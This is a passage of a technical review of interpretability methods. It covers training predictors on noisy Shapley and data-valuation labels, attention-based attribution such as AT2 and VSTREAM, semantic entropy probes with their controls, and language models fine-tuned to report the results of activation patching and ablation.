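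Covert and colleagues attribute the failure to bias, but bias does not fully explain it. The labels have an expected squared error of *B* + *V*, while a perfectly trained predictor has an error of *B*, which cannot be larger. Perhaps these labels had so little noise that averaging barely reduced the error, and the predictor's fitting error added to the bias.

The method also works for data valuation. Covert and colleagues valued the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. For each sample, they drew a random set of 100 to 1,000 images, trained a simple classifier with and without the image being valued, and recorded the change in accuracy. With five samples per image, the averages had a correlation of 0.58 with reference values from 10,000 samples. A predictor trained on those averages reached 0.81. If noise variance is inversely proportional to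 the number of samples, averaging alone would need about 19 samples per image to reach 0.81, so the predictor reduces the number of samples needed roughly fourfold.

The predictor was even better at finding the mislabelled images. It ranked a random mislabelled image below a random correct one 98.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the five-sample averages and 94.1% for averages over 100 samples. By the same calculation, the 100-sample averages should correlate with the reference at about 0.95, so the predictor found errors better even though its values were further from the reference. Covert and colleagues suggest that it learned a more general notion of value because it trained on the raw images, whereas the small classifiers behind the labels used features from another network. That helps with cleaning a dataset, but it is a drawback for anyone studying the reference values themselves.

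The gain depends on how many cases the predictor is trained on. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, predictors were trained with 50 samples per record. With 10,000 records, their predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference. With 250 records, they were only slightly better than the raw averages.

### Weaker results for LIME and Banzhaf values

Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every subset equal weight, so they depend mostly on subsets with about half of the features. LIME, as usually applied to images, also depends mostly on subsets of about this size. A classifier often still assigns a high probability to its answer when half of a photograph is missing, and removing one more patch then changes that probability almost not at all. As a result, patch scores are tiny for most photographs and large for a few.

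Squared error depends mainly on the few large scores. A predictor can reduce it by getting those right and predicting almost zero for everything else. In tests by Covert and colleagues, the predictions had a lower squared error than the labels but ranked the patches within each photograph less accurately. Shapley values mostly avoid this problem because the scores for each photograph must add up to the total change in the output, which keeps their scale more consistent.

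Rescaling every label to the same length made the predictions' rankings somewhat better than the labels' rankings, although for LIME this helped only when the labels were noisy. The squared error of the Banzhaf predictions became worse than their labels' error. Rescaling also introduces bias, because the length of a noisy label is noisy. Some bias can therefore be worth accepting if only the ranking matters. For example, a bias that multiplies all the scores in a photograph by 0.9 does not change their order.

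### FastSHAP: training without stored labels

Before anyone had tested noisy labels widely, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train a Shapley predictor with no labels at all. They used KernelSHAP's least-squares problem as the training loss. If *f(S)* is the target model's output with only the features in *S* present, and *φ<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the predicted value of feature *i* for input *x*, the loss is

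$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(f(S)-f(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^{2}\Bigr].$$

The random subsets *S* are mostly very small or very large. The predicted values must add up to the total change in the output, so FastSHAP divides any shortfall equally among the features.

In the earlier example of the film review "not bad", adding "not" alone changed the output by −0.1, adding "bad" alone by −0.4 and adding both by +0.2. The loss is the average of (−0.1 − *φ*<sub>not</sub>)² and (−0.4 − *φ*<sub>bad</sub>)², and the two values must sum to 0.2. The loss is lowest when "not" gets 0.25 and "bad" gets −0.05, which are the exact Shapley values. It is still 0.1225 there, because no pair of additive scores can reproduce all the outputs. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the scores are.

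For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues ran the target model on 32 to 64 subsets of each sampled input. They drew new subsets each time training returned to an input, so the sampling noise averages out as it does with noisy labels. FastSHAP stores no labels, but it still has to run the target model on these subsets. The target model stays fixed during training, unlike in methods that train an explainer together with its evaluator.

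On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Covert and colleagues found FastSHAP and stochastic amortization about equally accurate on photographs when given equal compute. Stochastic amortization is simpler and also suits quantities with no natural least-squares form, such as data values.

FastSHAP can have biased training targets too. Most models cannot process an input with missing features, so by default Jethani and colleagues train another network to estimate the target model's average output given the features that remain. Any systematic error in this network carries over into the Shapley values.

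Beechey and Şimşek (2025) measured this effect in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough to compute exact answers (8 features and 53 states). They wanted to know how each feature of the board affects the probability of an agent's next move. *f(S)* is the average probability of the move over all states that share the features in *S*. They trained one predictor on the exact averages, another on a network's estimates of them, and a third on the move's probability in a single random state that shared the features in *S*. This last label is very noisy but unbiased.

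Training on single random states gave the same accuracy as training on the exact averages, while the network's estimates gave a higher error. Using single states also halved the total training time, since there was no extra network to train. This is cleaner evidence than the failure of SGD-Shapley because only the source of *f(S)* differed, but it comes from a tiny game. In versions with up to 36 features, Beechey and Şimşek could not check the predictions against exact values, and they warn that a low training loss there shows only that the predictions agree with the approximate targets.

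*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) uses the FastSHAP loss to train a predictor for neural networks that replace physical simulations. The predictor estimates how much each region of the input contributes to the network's output at one point. The table covers the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and shows median correlations with a reference computed from 300,000 evaluations. KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations on the two coarser grids and 2,048 on the finest.

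| Grid points | KernelSHAP | Learned predictor | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 256 | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.958 |

The predictor was far better than KernelSHAP on the finest grid, but Integrated Gradients was better still and needs no training. Where Integrated Gradients matched the predictor's quality, it took less than twice as long per explanation. The predictor had to produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before it saved more time than its training took, depending on the equation and the method it replaced. The predictor is more useful for yes-or-no outputs, where the gradient is zero and Integrated Gradients returned only zeros. The predictor's correlations for these outputs were 0.990, 0.975 and 0.831 on the three grids.

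Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained similar predictors to compare eight definitions of a missing feature on data about credit, fraud and other risks. When zeros replaced the missing features, the predictor and a high-sample KernelSHAP run ranked the same feature as most important about 90% of the time. They conclude that the differences they observed come from the definitions, not the approximation. This is reasonable for large differences, but prediction error alone could explain why two definitions give different top features in only a tenth of cases.

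### Near-exact labels for text

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, tried to remove the noise before training. They had found KernelSHAP unstable on text, with two runs of 200 subsets each on Yelp reviews producing word rankings that correlated at only 0.16. So they made their labels by adding each review's words in 25 random orders and averaging each word's effect. This took 184 seconds per review, and two such runs correlated at 0.84.

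Their predictor takes less than 0.05 seconds, and they report that it is up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 subsets. It is also more accurate, correlating with the labels at 0.61 compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP. The speed-up is larger at equal accuracy, since three random orders reach a correlation of 0.60 but should take about 22 seconds, more than 400 times as long. The predictor did worse on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its correlation there was 0.42, about the same as that of two random orders.

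Most of the compute went into the labels. About 5,000 were enough for good results on Yelp, but at 184 seconds each they take 255 hours on one GPU. Including that time, the predictor catches up with three random orders after about 42,000 reviews, and with 200-subset KernelSHAP only after about 270,000. Random orders give unbiased estimates, so Yang and colleagues could probably have used fewer orders per review and labelled more reviews for the same compute.

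They also tried FastSHAP with 32 subsets per review, and its correlation on Yelp was only 0.18. The small batches that fitted into GPU memory are a more likely cause than the unstable targets they blame. FastSHAP averages over new subsets as it trains, and Covert and colleagues later got good results on photographs with 32 subsets per step.

### Choosing the number of samples per label

Suppose a budget of *K* samples pays for *N* labels with *s* samples each, so that *K* = *Ns*. If a single sample has variance *σ*², a label has variance *σ*²/*s*. In ordinary linear regression with *p* parameters, label noise adds about *p*/*N* times this variance to the squared error of the predictions, which is

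$$\frac{p}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{s}=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Label noise adds the same error however the researcher divides the budget between samples per label and number of cases, but labelling more cases exposes the predictor to more variety. A sensible default is therefore to use as few samples per label as the estimator allows and label as many cases as possible. Neural networks do not follow this formula exactly, and Covert and colleagues leave the best division an open question.

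Some situations call for more samples per label. KernelSHAP needs more subsets than features to solve its least-squares problem reliably, and its bias falls as it samples more subsets, whereas a single random order gives an unbiased estimate. If there are only 250 cases to label, extra compute can only make those labels more accurate. Very noisy labels can also make training unstable, although larger batches or more steps may solve this.

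Covert and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance how much labelling a given accuracy requires. A small pilot can help. A researcher could label 400 cases with 64 samples each and 1,600 cases with 16 samples each, so that both sets use 25,600 samples. They could then train a predictor on each set and compare the two predictors on a few accurately measured cases.

Deciding when to stop training does not require accurate labels. If the labels are unbiased, the noise *V* adds the same amount to every predictor's expected loss on fresh, independent labels, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest true error. Covert and colleagues used validation labels with a single sample per image for CIFAR-10.

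### Testing a label source for bias

The squared error of individual labels is a misleading test because it combines bias and noise, and SGD-Shapley often looked best by that measure. Repeated runs can separate the two. A researcher measures a few dozen cases accurately, runs the labeling procedure *R* times on each with different random seeds, and averages the results for each case. The expected squared distance between these averages and the reference values is *B* + *V*/*R*, where *B* is the squared bias and *V* is the variance of a single run. The spread of the runs gives *V*, and subtracting *V*/*R* leaves an estimate of *B*. If that estimate exceeds the squared error the researcher can tolerate, more labels from the same source will not solve the problem.

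Small biases take many runs to detect. For source A, with a noise variance of 16, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.4. That is enough to detect a bias of 1 in a single case, but detecting a bias of 0.1 would take about 6,400 runs. Pooling the cases reduces this number if the bias has the same sign in all of them.

Some sources of bias are visible in the procedure itself. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes how Ghorbani and Zou's data valuation method records zero for the remaining points when it stops adding points early. Covert and colleagues left out this shortcut because it would bias both the labels and the predictions. Attribution patching scores would also be biased labels. They have no sampling noise for a given pair of prompts, so all their error comes from the approximation, and a predictor trained on them would learn that error.

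Applying a curved function to an unbiased estimate usually creates bias too. If a language model's answers fall into two equally likely meanings, the semantic entropy is 0.69, but the entropy calculated from ten sampled answers averages only 0.64. Labels calculated this way are biased if the reference measurement is the entropy over all possible answers, but unbiased if the researcher defines it as the average entropy of ten sampled answers.

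Problems with a known mathematical solution provide another check, but they also test the target model. Stiller and colleagues used the advection equation, in which a pattern moves without changing shape, so the value at each point depends only on one point upstream. Their predictor gave weight to the correct upstream point but scored the output point itself highest. They attribute this to the target network, which has connections that pass the local value directly to the output. An exact ablation of that point in the target network could show whether the error came from the network or the predictor.

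## Predicting from attention weights and hidden states

Unbiased labels let a predictor average out noise, but they cannot supply information that its inputs lack. If *z* stands for the inputs and *a* for the reference value, the smallest mean squared error that any predictor *g* can reach is

$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-g(z))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid z)\bigr],$$

which is the average spread of the reference values among cases with identical inputs. Neither more labels nor a larger predictor can reduce it.

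Attention weights and hidden states (the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer) are convenient inputs because the target model already computes them while it answers. But the model computes its attention weights before it picks the next word, so they are the same whichever word it picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model whose next word is "cat" with probability 0.5 and "dog" with probability 0.4. An earlier sentence about a cat would make "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, so ablating it would have opposite effects on the two answers. AT2 uses only attention weights, so it gives the sentence the same score for both answers. The problem is smaller for long answers, because each chosen word affects the attention weights for the words after it.

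### How AT2 learns a coefficient for each head

AT2 scores *sources*, which can be tokens, sentences or passages of the input. For each training example, the target model generates a response. AT2's training procedure then masks a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and records the probability *f(v)* that the model assigns to a sentence *Y* of that response. The vector *v* has a 1 for each remaining source and a 0 for each masked one.

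The features come from the original run, with nothing masked. For head *h* in layer *ℓ*, the feature of source *s* is the attention that its tokens receive, averaged over the tokens of *Y*:

$$A_{\ell h}(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{i\in s}\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(i,j).$$

With *θ* for the coefficient of each head, the score of a source and the prediction for an ablation are

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}A_{\ell h}(s),\qquad \hat f(v)=\sum_s v_s\,\tau(s).$$

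Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the attention of all heads. It then adjusts them to maximise the correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities across the 32 ablations of each example. The probabilities are first converted to logits, log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which stretches the ends of the scale and suits a linear model better.

Suppose a model had only two heads, with learned coefficients of 3 and 0.1. Sentence A receives attention of 0.20 from the first head and 0.30 from the second, so its score is 0.63. Sentence B receives 0.05 and 0.60, so its score is 0.21. Averaging the two heads would have ranked B first, with 0.325 to A's 0.25.

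Heads in real models differ in this way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, about the shortest field goal in a report on a football game. One head attended strongly to the distances of the three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

### Linear datamodeling score and top-k drop

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests whether the scores predict the effects of new random ablations. They add up the scores of the sources that remain after each ablation, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities.

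Suppose three sentences have scores of 5, 1 and 0. Four ablations keep, in turn, only the first sentence, the last two, the first two and the last one, so the scores of the kept sentences sum to 5, 1, 6 and 0. If the measured probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, ranking the ablations by these sums gets only the top two in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

The *top-k drop* tests only the top of the ranking. It is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the *k* highest-scoring sources:

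$$\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k).$$

With natural logarithms, a drop of 1 means that the probability falls to 37% of its original value.

The LDS adds up the effects of individual sources, so even perfect measurements of each source on its own can score below 1. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. No pair of additive scores fits both results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights also fail to capture such interactions.

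In tests on news summaries, question answering and the written reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model, with 400 examples from each dataset, AT2 performed about as well as per-example surrogates fitted with many ablations. It also consistently beat a gradient baseline and averaged attention, which did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Both are fairly weak baselines because their scores can't be negative, so they can't represent a sentence that makes the answer less likely. Averaged attention is never negative, and the gradient baseline adds up the absolute values of the gradient for each source.

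AT2 trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, did about as well on the summaries and questions as versions trained on each task's own data. The useful heads therefore seem to be much the same across tasks, and one set of labels can serve several tasks. Coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Choosing passages with AT2 improved the answers more than choosing them with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations of the same text. This fits the earlier finding that a predictor can be more accurate than its labels, since 32 ablations give a noisy estimate for any one text.

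The method depends on the target model's architecture. *Jevidence* (2026) adapts AT2 to models that choose among options without writing a response. Some Qwen models have linear-attention layers, which have no attention weights to read, so the adapted version uses only the other layers. The linear-attention layers also affect the labels, because masking a token's attention weights does not stop the token from influencing the output through those layers.

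### VSTREAM and the baseline of random scores

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason in text about an image. Its method, VSTREAM, divides the image into 16 to 128 regions with similar content and predicts how much masking each region would lower the log-probability of a step in the reasoning. As in AT2, the features are attention weights, each head has one coefficient, and training maximises correlation over 32 random masks per example. The scores for one step appear while the model is writing the next.

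The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over math, science, documents, code and general images. InputGrad uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, TAM combines attention weights with the size of the vectors they carry, and AttnLRP traces relevance backwards through the network.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
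| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| InputGrad | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM is barely more accurate than AttnLRP or TAM, neither of which needs training, but it is about 80 to 110 times faster.

Its LDS of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks, because random scores reach 0.31, where a correlation of about 0 would be expected. Kang and colleagues describe their LDS as a correlation across regions, but they may have computed it over random subsets of regions, as for AT2. In that case, if the random scores are all positive, their sum depends mostly on how many regions remain visible. The model's confidence in its original text usually rises with that number, so a method can get a positive LDS without any information about which regions matter.

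Even measuring the effect of removal directly doesn't give an LDS of 1. Averaged over four models, the LDS is 0.72 for direct measurement, 0.70 for VSTREAM and 0.30 for random scores. VSTREAM therefore covers about 95% of the distance between random scores and direct measurement.

Transfer between kinds of task also looks weaker when random scores are the baseline. Kang and colleagues report that a predictor trained on one kind of task keeps 75% to 90% of its LDS on most others. For example, VSTREAM's LDS on documents is 0.70 when trained on documents and 0.54, or 77% as much, when trained on math. But random scores have an LDS of 0.32 on documents, so the version trained on math keeps only 58% of the advantage over them. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of task removes this loss.

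Kang and colleagues also tried a larger predictor, but replacing the 1,152 coefficients with a neural network of 295,424 parameters raised *R*² only from 0.65 to 0.67. The remaining error therefore probably comes mostly from information the averaged attention weights leave out, though the network may also need more training data.

### Rankings without units

Correlation does not change when all predictions are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant:

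$$\rho(c\hat f+b,\,f)=\rho(\hat f,f)\qquad\text{for }c>0.$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have the same training loss as scores of 10, 20 and 30. An AT2 score of 0.4 does not mean that removing the sentence lowers a probability or a logit by 0.4.

AT2 and VSTREAM compute the correlation separately for each example, so training also does nothing to keep the scale consistent between examples. The scores can be used to find which sentence mattered most for one answer, but comparing how much the context mattered for different answers needs further checks. Averaging the scores over many texts may also give some texts far too much weight. The *R*² of 0.65 for VSTREAM is about the square of the reported correlation of 0.81, so it probably allows for rescaling too and can't confirm that the scale is consistent.

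Researchers who need to convert scores into effect sizes can measure the exact effects in some examples and fit a line from scores to effects for each example. If the slopes are similar, one conversion factor works for all examples. If they vary widely, the scores are only comparable within an example.

### Training only on correct answers

Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples that the target model answered correctly, then used it to compare successful and failed reasoning. They treated the predicted effects of the regions at each step as a point and measured the path these points traced over the chain of reasoning. On Qwen3-VL, with 1,500 chains in each group, the average path length was 0.003 for successful chains and 0.006 for failed ones. Tortuosity, the path length divided by the distance between start and end, was 13.7 for successful chains and 25.4 for failed ones.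 They conclude that failed reasoning repeatedly switches between regions.

Prediction errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose the true effects never change during a chain, but each prediction has an independent random error. The predicted point then jumps around a fixed position. Each jump is about as long as the distance between the first and last points, so the tortuosity is roughly the number of steps. If a predictor makes larger errors on failed chains, their paths will look longer even if the model's use of the image is just as stable. Longer chains would also have longer paths and higher tortuosity, so a fair comparison needs chains with similar numbers of steps.

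Kang and colleagues acknowledge that VSTREAM may be less calibrated on incorrect reasoning, and their test suggests that it is also less accurate there. Fidelity stays stable in correct chains but starts to fall about 20% of the way through incorrect ones. They present this drop as an early warning of failure, but it also weakens their comparison of paths in correct and incorrect chains, which uses predicted effects for both. Exact ablations on a sample of each would show how much of the difference is real.

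The results on hallucinations, where the model describes an object that is not in the image, are also inconsistent. The predicted effects were slightly more concentrated on a few regions for hallucinations than for successful answers (0.228 versus 0.209), but the paper's analysis of individual failures describes the maps for hallucinated text as often diffuse.

Tortuosity measured 30% of the way through a chain separates failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.69, and the cause of that separation matters little to someone who only wants to predict failure. AUROC is the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

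### Semantic entropy probes

Attention weights describe how a model draws on its input. Kossen and colleagues instead use a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a property from hidden states, to predict how much a model's answers would vary.

For each training question, the method generates one answer by always taking the most likely token and saves the hidden states. It then samples ten more answers, computes their semantic entropy and labels it high or low, using the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from one hidden state. Training doesn't require known correct answers, so any suitable set of questions will work.

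A question with entropy just above the cut-off gets the same label as one with ten different answers, and a question near the cut-off can change label when the model samples ten new answers. The probe estimates the chance that the label is high, not the entropy itself.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes at every layer and at two token positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. Across models and datasets, probes on the answer token predicted the high and low labels with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes on the question token were only slightly worse, so a single forward pass can flag an uncertain question before the model answers. Later layers worked best for short answers, while middle layers were more often best for full sentences, perhaps because the last layers mainly prepare the next token.

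They also checked whether the probe's estimates change when the entropy does. Adding a passage that contains the answer raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 26% to 78% and lowered the average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it was not trained on inputs with such passages. This is encouraging, but the probe could be responding to any long passage. Adding passages of similar length without the answer would test that.

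The obvious alternative to the entropy probe is a probe trained directly on whether answers are correct. On datasets used in training, the two probes were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. Depending on the model, average AUROC ranged from 2.0 points higher for the correctness probe to 2.8 points higher for the entropy probe. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probe was better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Neither probe matched the full semantic entropy calculation.

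Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Semantic entropy may be easier to read from hidden states because it depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. Alternatively, correctness probes may learn which subjects the model is good at, which helps little on a new dataset.

### Later tests of entropy probes

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replicated the basic result on a small Qwen model. Probes recovered semantic-entropy labels from the model's hidden states, and worked better on deeper layers.

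A probe that reproduces semantic entropy perfectly would still miss the errors that entropy misses. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) compared full semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions. Entropy detected wrong answers better for Llama (AUROC 0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 against 0.750). The correctness probe was better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma at 0.752. Qwen gave many of its wrong answers consistently, so their entropy was close to 0. Combining the correctness probe with semantic entropy or an entropy probe generally improved detection.

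Results for code are weaker. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, trained entropy probes for three small models, grouping programs by their behavior instead of their text. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and correctness was only −0.196 to −0.475. When the models rewrote programs that the probe marked as uncertain, the share of HumanEval programming problems they solved fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. But these tests measure whether uncertainty predicts correctness, so the probes could fail them even if they reproduce semantic entropy well.

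The choice of inputs also affects how well correctness probes transfer. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a probe on hidden states and a probe on the entropy of attention heads both reached an AUROC of 0.87 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the hidden-state probe fell to 0.62 and the attention probe only to 0.74. Hidden states contain much more information, which gives a probe more ways to learn patterns that hold only in its training data. Attention-based probes can also transfer poorly. Lookback Lens, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

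### Probes that read the topic or the difficulty

A probe can score well without detecting the quantity it is meant to predict. Suppose half of a dataset's questions are about history and half about geography, and the model has high entropy on 80% of the history questions but only 20% of the geography questions. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80. However, it gives every history question the same score, so it cannot distinguish the history questions with high entropy from the others.

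This seems to have happened in one of Kossen and colleagues' tests. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the entropy probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers. BioASQ was the only dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues think that recognising such questions was enough for the probe to reach a high AUROC.

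*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect probes that learn the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the *control task* gives each distinct word the same random tag wherever it appears. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

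But low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses the language model itself reached about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random tags, which makes it look unselective. The paper argues that hidden states may contain the identity of each word, which a probe could use to look up the random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the minimum number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so a probe scores worse when the labels are hard to learn.

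Random tags for words are not a useful control for semantic entropy, because the test questions are new and the likely shortcuts are topic, question type and difficulty. A better control preserves the shortcut but removes any other relationship between the hidden states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. The same test would work for entropy probes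 if labels were shuffled among questions of the same topic and type.

Another check is to train a predictor on the question alone, without the target model's hidden states. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use the term "question-side effect" for the accuracy achievable from the question alone. They subtract it from the full predictor's accuracy to estimate how much the model's internal state contributes. They conclude that existing methods for predicting wrong answers rely heavily on the question. In many subject areas of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B answered nearly all or nearly none of the questions correctly, so the subject alone often predicts whether the model will answer correctly.

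The subtraction attributes to the question any predictive information that the question and the hidden states share. If the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.75 and adding hidden states raises it to 0.80, the hidden states contribute 0.05 beyond the question, but they might reach 0.78 on their own. The difference is a sensible way to decide whether reading hidden states is worth the effort, but it does not measure how much information they contain.

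Such comparisons have had mixed results. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for predictors based on words, word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used probes to predict which families of physics problems make a model sensitive to misleading shortcuts. Adding hidden states to a predictor raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 families, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. A probe trained on correctness predicted this sensitivity about as well as one trained on sensitivity, which suggests that both probes partly detect problem difficulty.

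Shi and colleagues counted the different meanings among their Qwen model's answers to each question, and the counts overlapped widely between questions that HotpotQA labels as easy, medium or hard. The labels therefore don't explain most of the model's uncertainty, although a question labeled easy may still be difficult for a small model.

Attribution methods also need a baseline that doesn't use the target model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 only with methods that use the model, whereas *Jevidence* also includes BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. In the football example, the response repeats the distances 27, 21 and 25 from the report, so a search for matching words would find the same tokens as the best attention head.

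## Training a language model to report the results

Unlike a probe, which outputs one number in answer to one question, a language model can report a result in a sentence. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned language models to state the outcomes of patching and ablation and to describe internal features. The fine-tuned model, which they call the *explainer*, can be a copy of the target model or a different model, and the target model itself stays fixed.

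### Patches, hints and features

The patching experiments use factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. Li and colleagues run the same prompt with Rome in place of Paris and patch its activations into the Paris run, at one token and across a block of eight or nine layers. The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the position of the patch and the average of the patched activations. It is trained to report either that the answer stays "France" or that it changes, for example to "Italy".

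The input ablation task uses multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "The answer is B." The label is whether the target model's answer would change if the hint were removed, and what it would change to.

In the third task, the explainer describes features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that splits an activation into many directions, called features, each of which tends to be active on one type of text. The public database Neuronpedia holds short descriptions of these features, which a language model wrote after reading texts that activate them. Li and colleagues replace a word in the explainer's prompt with a feature's vector and train the explainer to output that feature's description.

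The table shows results for the first two tasks with Qwen3-8B as the target. A statement counts as an exact match only if both parts are right. The F1 score covers only whether the answer changes. For each of the two outcomes, it combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases found, and the two resulting scores are then averaged.

| Explainer | Patching, exact match | Patching, F1 | Ablation, exact match | Ablation, F1 |
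|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 8.9% | 44.4 |

The untrained model is almost useless as an explainer. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint tests, although removing the hint changed the answer in about two thirds of them.

The activation adds surprisingly little to the trained explainer's accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen explainer without it, the exact-match score on patching fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than the score of the Llama explainer that did receive the activation. A copy of the target can probably compute the target's normal answer from the prompt alone, which helps with every statement.

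Much of the rest could come from simple rules about position. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, patching the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases, while patching the words of the relation in the last eight layers changed it in 22 of 370. Li and colleagues list these counts for every kind of token and block of layers, so we can calculate how well a lookup table would do. A table that uses only the block of layers and whether the token belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer in the list or another answer in the list, and always predicts the more common outcome from the training data, has an F1 of about 74. The trained Llama explainer scores 77.5 with the activation and 73.9 without it. A new explainer of this kind should therefore have to beat a lookup table as well as an untrained model.

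### Descriptions that score higher than their labels

Li and colleagues score feature descriptions with a *simulator*, a language model that reads a description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. Descriptions by the trained Llama explainer scored 45.1 on features of its own target, while the Neuronpedia descriptions of the same features scored 43.3.

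An explainer can outscore its labels because the simulator scores both against the feature's real activity. As with noisy Shapley labels, training averages out random errors in the Neuronpedia descriptions. For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia describes it as technical terms related to computation, while the explainer describes it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues also inspected 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had given the lowest score for similarity to the label. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to poor labels and only about 27% to clear errors by the explainer.

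However, the lead over the labels is small. The simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia descriptions, so it may favour their typical wording, which the explainer has learned too.

### Unfamiliar vectors

The explainers trained only on features, but a researcher may want to describe other vectors, such as a full activation or the difference between two activations. The table shows simulator scores for descriptions of vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. The nearest-neighbour method copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. The untrained model had five attempts at describing each vector, and only the best counted.

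| Method | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
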